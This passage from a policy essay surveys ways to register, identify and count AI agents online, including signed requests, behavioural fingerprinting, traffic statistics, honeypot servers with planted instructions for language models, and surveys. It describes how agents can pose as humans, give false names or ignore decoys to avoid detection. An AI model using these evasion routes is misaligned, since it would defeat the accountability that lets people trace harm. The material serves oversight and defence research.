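Gottheimer's comparison with cars has the same weakness. He pointed out that a licence plate lets the police, or a driver whose car has been hit, find out who is responsible. Plates work partly because anyone can see when a car doesn't have one, whereas an agent without a code can look exactly like its owner using a browser.

Within that limit, a register can be useful long before it is complete. If a registered agent orders €2,000 of furniture by mistake, the shop and the authorities have a person to turn to, however many other agents are unregistered. This requires the kind of authentication Ansper asked for, because without it the owner can plausibly claim that someone else used the code. Estonia would do better to settle how to authenticate owners before it issues codes than to count on fixing it later.

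Services can also require a code before they accept an agent. If a bank allowed automated payments only from registered agents, owners who wanted that service would register without an inspector having to look for them. Warner's draft has the right incentive because it offers access in exchange for registration. But home users would have to put their names on a government list to let their own software shop for them. A regulator could reduce this burden by exempting low-value purchases.

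None of this finds agents whose owners want to hide, or counts the agents outside the register. Registration is useful for establishing who is responsible for agents that deal openly with banks, shops and public offices. But a government could easily be mistaken if it took a growing register as a sign of growing control, since the number of unregistered agents might be growing faster.

Warner's draft would require platforms to report to the FTC when they refuse an agent on privacy or security grounds, and the public could read those reports. It would not require them to report refusing an agent for being unregistered. If platforms also reported how many agents they refused for that reason, the FTC would have at least one figure about agents outside its list, although it would cover only those the platforms had recognised as agents.

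## Observing agents at the services they use

A register lists only the agents whose owners come forward, but unregistered agents still leave records at the services they use. If an agent books a train, the railway's website receives its requests, and if it edits a program, the code repository records the change. This happens even when the model and the agent software both run on a home computer. The service has to work out whether an agent sent the request and, if so, whose agent it was.

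### Agents that declare themselves

The simplest declaration is the user-agent string, a line of text that gives a program's name to each website it visits. Any program can give a false name. HUMAN Security, a company that sells bot detection, found in *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) that many requests in the name of ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity crawlers did not come from the operators' systems. A website can check the name against the internet addresses that the operator publishes, but Staufer and colleagues found stable names and published address ranges for only 7 of the 30 agents in their index.

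A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. In the method Akamai describes, called Web Bot Auth, the agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a standard address on its website. The agent uses the secret key to sign part of each request, and adds an expiry time and the published key's identifier. The website, or a security company working for it, then fetches the published key and checks the signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft standard. Meunier works at Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, and Major works at Google.

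The signature identifies the operator but does not identify the user. A shop that receives a signed request from ChatGPT Agent can tell that OpenAI's agent sent it, but only OpenAI can look up the customer.

The identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 could carry more information. Their designers would have to decide which actions carry an identifier, who can see it, and whether it points to one particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved. A bank transfer might carry an identifier that only the bank sees, while a visit to a news site carries none. Chan and colleagues also proposed attaching an "agent card", which could list the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for the agent. If victims reported a scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the payments to the card and ask the deployer to shut the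 agent down. A more detailed card would help investigators more but also reveal more about the user. Meunier has since drafted a registry and a "Signature Agent Card" for signed requests, according to the reference list of *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal on consent and payment for agents' use of websites.

Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues studied, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Large companies have since adopted the method quickly. The security company CHEQ reports that Shopify announced support in May 2026 and Google began signing the requests of its bots and crawlers in June. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, Amazon's service for running agents signs by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures. Lumar still calls the method "niche on the open web". A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical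 standards, adopted its first draft only in September. There seems to be no published figure for the share of agent requests that are signed, so people outside these companies can't work out how much agent traffic the method covers.

### Agents that look like people

Six of the 30 agents in the index use a browser name like Chrome's and connect from the user's own machine or home network. An agent on a home laptop shares an internet address with the rest of the household, so a website can't tell them apart by address or browser name. It can still observe how the visitor behaves.

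For *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria built a decoy website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied to a forum post. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use, each made 1,000 visits. Fifty-six students did each task three times on their own computers. The site recorded 418 features of each visitor's browser and machine, and 50 of how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse.

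The browser features alone gave an F1 score of 0.82, because agents on the same computer often looked identical. The behavioural features gave 0.999. Some agents pasted whole answers into a form, and those that typed left an average of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys, whereas someone typing 60 words a minute leaves about 200. Agents also scrolled in jumps. Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare's bot detection on the same seven agents, and it caught one.

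These results don't show how well the method would work on a busy website. With behaviour and browser features combined, the classifier made no mistakes on its test data, but that data included only about 109 human sessions, so the true error rate could be as high as about 2.7%. On a site with 10,000 visits, 100 of them by agents, that rate would flag about 270 people, nearly three quarters of all flagged visitors. Existing detectors may do worse. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems misfired on 7% to 15% of real traffic. Developers can also make agents behave more like people, so any detector will need constant updating.

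Many agents use online services without any mouse activity. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that a coding agent reading software documentation may send only one or two requests per session. It fetches the whole page at once, and the site's analytics record no clicks or scrolling. The site then has little to analyse besides the timing and technical form of the requests.

### Measured shares of traffic

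Companies that handle web traffic publish many figures on bots, a category that also includes search engines' crawlers and programs that collect training data. Osmonbekov reports that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026, by Cloudflare's count. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) took data from the same company and found that bots made only 34.8% of all requests that month. The two figures probably differ because a person's browser also loads images, fonts and scripts, while many bots fetch only the page. They are consistent if a person's browser makes

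(57.5 ÷ 42.5) × (65.2 ÷ 34.8) ≈ 2.5

times as many requests per page as a bot. The French company Thales put automated traffic at 53% for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*, but Thales measured the traffic of the sites it defends, where TechnologyChecker says bots concentrate.

None of these figures is the share of traffic that comes from agents, although the labels sometimes suggest it. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, says that "agent traffic" has passed a historic threshold, but its figure covers all non-human traffic.

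HUMAN Security analysed more than a quadrillion interactions at its customers' sites in 2025 and divided AI-driven traffic into crawlers that gather training data, scrapers that fetch fresh information for AI products, and agents that navigate pages, fill in forms and make purchases. Agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold, but still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December. The company's chief executive told MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) that agents accounted for about 2% of all the online traffic the company observed. Both figures can be true only if AI systems generate nearly all traffic, so he may have rounded the 1.7% and left out that it was a share of AI-driven traffic.

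The 1.7% also depends on which agents HUMAN Security can recognise. Over the year, crawlers and scrapers made up 99.4% of AI-driven traffic and agents 0.6%. In the company's list of the most active programs, the AI browser Comet accounts for 0.4% and ChatGPT Agent for 0.2%. Rounding could hide some others, but these two products seem to account for almost all the agent traffic the company counted. The company's definition of agents includes OpenClaw, but copies that browse from home connections barely appear in the total.

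Cloudflare uses the category "user action" for AI systems that fetch a page because a user asked for something. TechnologyChecker puts it at 3.66% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, AI bots made 4.2% of page requests and Google's main crawler made 4.5%, according to Cloudflare. If those shares still hold, user action accounts for about 0.3% of page requests. This figure includes chatbots looking something up but excludes agents that work through the user's own browser.

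Agents are much more common at services that developers use than on the web as a whole, so a web-wide average would understate their share there. Osmonbekov reports that agents issue 70% of the commands that retrieve data from the payments company Stripe.

HUMAN Security found that 77% of agents' visits were to product and search pages, 8.8% to account pages and 2.3% to checkout pages. A service sees these actions more clearly than any other observer, but it can't easily tell their purpose. As HUMAN Security points out, an agent that browses quickly and buys something could be a shopping assistant or part of a fraud.

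### Decoy servers

A decoy solves part of this problem because ordinary customers have no reason to visit it. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI, set up servers that looked poorly protected and recorded every attempt to get in. To distinguish AI agents from ordinary attack programs, it put instructions in the servers' text that a language model might follow but a simple script would ignore, then checked whether the reply came about as quickly as a language model would respond.

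By December 2025, the servers had recorded 16,629,593 interactions. Fourteen passed the test with hidden instructions, and three, or about one in 5.5 million, passed both tests. These interactions predate OpenClaw's popularity. The share of attackers who used agents could be much higher than the share of interactions, because a single address made 156,368 interactions. The count also missed agents that ignored the hidden instructions, and newer models are better at ignoring them.

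In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) therefore designed decoys that don't depend on tricking the model. Their decoy offers something an attacker wants, such as passwords. To get it, the agent must do ordinary-looking things, such as naming its model when it connects or writing a short record explaining a change. Models differ in their wording and in which details they include, so the text is evidence of which model wrote it, even when the agent gives a false name. The decoy also delays some replies to measure how long the agent software waits before giving up.

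In laboratory tests, this method identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. It identified the right agent software out of four in 92% of runs. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped to identify them.

The method identifies the software but not its owner. When an agent declares no usable name, the classifier picks the known model whose writing is most similar, so it would misidentify any model outside that set, such as the unreleased OpenAI model in July's attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face might still have been able to work out which company to call from the model's resemblance to OpenAI's other models, but nobody has tested that.

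Decoys also give false alarms, which will become more common as more people use agents. In the laboratory study *Optional Traps* (2026), a harmless AI client took bait meant for attackers. Decoys record probes from people looking for agents too, and these probes are easy to mistake for a trend. In *Scanning for AI Models*, Bruneau (2026) noticed that sensors began receiving probes for OpenClaw, Claude and other AI software on 10 March, but the probes appeared to come from a single address.

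### Making identification a condition of access

Chan and colleagues propose that services grant access only to agents that meet visibility conditions, such as carrying an identifier. For example, a bank could accept payments only from registered agents. This would give owners a reason to register their agents, including self-hosted ones, because they want the bank's services regardless of where the model runs.

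An agent can avoid the condition by posing as a person on the bank's ordinary website. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring proof of human identity for high-risk actions, although agents might forge documents or use stolen ones. The requirement would also make people who never use agents identify themselves. Chan and colleagues expect many deployers to use the official interface anyway because it is more convenient. That seems right for businesses but not for fraudsters.

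They acknowledge objections to their own proposal. If useful services accept only agents from certified deployers, people will feel pressure to use those deployers, even ones that keep excessive logs or hand them to governments. A certified agent may also work badly for some users, such as speakers of less common languages. And if only a few deployers qualify, more of society will depend on them.

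Signed requests illustrate the concern about market power. According to Weiss and colleagues, more than 20% of the web is behind Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that operators apply to the company for "signed agent" status and must follow its policy, and that its larger customers can then set rules for all signed agents at once. Cloudflare's decisions could therefore affect whether an agent can use a large part of the web. Cloudflare doesn't force websites to block unsigned agents, but a website that wants a simple rule may well adopt the one Cloudflare offers.

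The most practical remedy Chan and colleagues suggest is a free certificate that any deployer can get automatically. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit whose free certificates helped most websites adopt encrypted connections. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), a study of how websites treat agents, also favours signed requests because they let operators prove their identity without owning a range of internet addresses. A hobbyist running OpenClaw could sign requests on the same terms as OpenAI. But a fraudster could also get a free certificate, so it would show that two requests came from the same source, not that the source is honest. A service that catches a fraudulent agent could still block its key.

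Another remedy is to require identifiers only for risky services. Chan and colleagues mention scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. This would spare most people the requirement with little loss of safety, because agents doing low-risk tasks, such as reading recipes, don't need identifiers.

The third option is to leave access open and change who pays when something goes wrong. A court or regulator could treat the owner of a self-hosted agent more leniently if the agent carried an identifier and kept logs. Chan and colleagues compare this to US health privacy law, under which following recognised standards can reduce fines. This approach matters only to owners who can be found and who have money to lose.

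The best policy probably combines free certificates with strict conditions at a few services, such as payments and laboratory suppliers. Elsewhere, refusing requests would cause more trouble than it prevented. Websites are already refusing more requests. TechnologyChecker reports that 37% of crawler requests ended in a "4xx" error in the third quarter of 2026, up from 14% a year earlier, though these errors include missing pages as well as deliberate blocks.

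### Add-ons, incidents and surveys

Some evidence about agents requires no help from deployers or services, such as download counts from the public catalogues where people get add-on tools for their agents. Counts like those in *How are AI agents used?*, described earlier, show what people want agents to do, often before any incident occurs. A surge in downloads of tools for moving money, for example, would be worth a bank regulator's attention. But automatic downloads inflate these counts too, and home-made tools never appear in them. Some add-ons are also not what they seem. DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* describes hundreds of malicious extensions on ClawHub, OpenClaw's catalogue.

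Incident reports can reveal an agent that no other method could find but, as with the registry described earlier, the number of entries is a poor measure of how many agents there are. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* is a single entry in an incident monitor, with a summary that software wrote from news articles. It covers tens of thousands of agents, while a scam with one victim might get its own entry or none. The number of entries also rises when journalists take more interest. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments first watch public channels for evidence of harm, then consider an ombudsman to whom people could report it and a duty to report major incidents. They warn that criminals could learn what works from detailed reports.

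Representative surveys are the only method that can reach agents on home computers without any trace of them online. Suppose 2% of adults in a country of 50 million adults run a self-hosted agent, which is one million people. A random sample of 5,000 would have a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.004

or 0.4 percentage points, so the estimate would usually fall between 800,000 and 1.2 million. That would be far better than anything available now.

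Misunderstanding is a bigger problem than sampling. If 1% of the people without an agent answer yes because they think ChatGPT counts, the estimate will be about 3%, or 1.5 million people. It would be better to ask whether any software on the person's own computer had sent messages, run commands or changed files for them in the past week. Some people will also hide their use of agents. The list experiment described earlier wouldn't help, because with 5,000 respondents its margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points, almost three times the share being measured.

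A survey also counts people better than it counts agents. If one person in 100,000 runs 5,000 agents, a sample of 5,000 people will probably include none of these people, and the estimated number of agents will be much too low. The US Census Bureau already asks businesses about their use of AI, as Stein and colleagues note, and could add a question about agents. Counting the largest fleets would still require records from model providers or cloud companies.

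### Which method for which task

The table compares these methods with those covered in earlier sections. The coverage column is a judgement because there is no independent count of all agents to check it against.

| Method | What it detects | Likely coverage | Main errors | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed requests | Agents whose operators sign | Some large vendors' agents, few self-hosted ones | Misses all unsigned agents; identifies the operator, not the user | Low, unless the card names the user |
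| Behaviour on web pages | Agents that click and type in a browser | Unknown outside the laboratory; none that only fetch pages | Flags people as agents; goes out of date | High, because it records every visitor's typing |
| Traffic shares | Agents with known names or patterns | Good for a few products, poor for home agents | Requests aren't agents; categories change | Low if companies publish only totals |
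| Decoy servers | Agents that look for weak systems | Tiny share of all agents, larger for attackers | Harmless agents take the bait; some attackers ignore it | Low |
| Add-on catalogues | Interest in particular tools | People who use public catalogues | Automatic downloads; home-made tools missing | Very low |
| Incident reports | Harm that somebody noticed | Small and unknown | Depends on press attention | Low if reports omit names |
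| Population surveys | People who report running agents | All households in principle | Misunderstanding, concealment, large fleets | Low if anonymous |
| Internet scans | Control panels open to the internet | Mostly rented servers | Duplicates, decoys, abandoned copies | Low |
| Model providers' records | Tool calls to their models | Most highly capable agents, no local models | Can't reliably group calls into agents | High if they keep the text |
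| Employers' searches | Agents on work accounts and machines | Good at work, very poor on personal machines | Home-made scripts; shared logins | Moderate, for employees |
| Cloud companies' billing | Customers with many busy chips | Large fleets only | Other heavy users look the same | Low, but high if they look inside machines |
| Government registers | Owners who come forward | Unknown | False or abandoned entries | Moderate, because names go on a list |

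To estimate total use, a government should start with a random survey of households and another of businesses. Both should ask which company's model, if any, the agent uses, so the government can compare the answers with that company's records. If the survey implies 400,000 users of one provider's models for agents and the provider's records suggest 300,000, the survey probably overstates use by about a third. The government could try the same correction on the estimate for local models, but the result would be uncertain because the two groups of users may misreport differently. Traffic shares should not be used to estimate the total, but they can show which services agents use most.

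Tracing a harmful agent starts with the victim's log, which has the times, the text of the requests and the network address. If the request carries a signature, the operator can look up the account. If it doesn't, a decoy may narrow down the model, and the likely provider can then search its records for calls at those times, provided it kept the text. If the agent runs on a local model, investigators have only the network address, and they usually need a court order to learn from the internet company who was using it. That person may be another victim, since attackers have been hijacking exposed OpenClaw servers and launching attacks from them, according to DataDome.

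A household survey that takes months is too slow to catch a sudden rise in agent use. Frequent scans work well for this, as Censys showed when OpenClaw spread in January, though no scan could count every copy. Daily counts of add-on downloads would cover some of the agents that scans miss, including those on home computers.

Anyone using these series should check each jump against another source before acting on it. On 24 September 2026, Cloudflare's figure for bots' share of traffic rose by about two percentage points, with increases in the United States, Germany and Singapore on the same day. TechnologyChecker thinks Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated. In June, Anthropic's share of the bot traffic that Cloudflare verifies had jumped from under 2.5% to 12.7%, probably because Cloudflare had begun to recognise one of Anthropic's programs. A real surge in agents should also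 show up in add-on downloads or daily scans, which don't depend on how Cloudflare classifies traffic.
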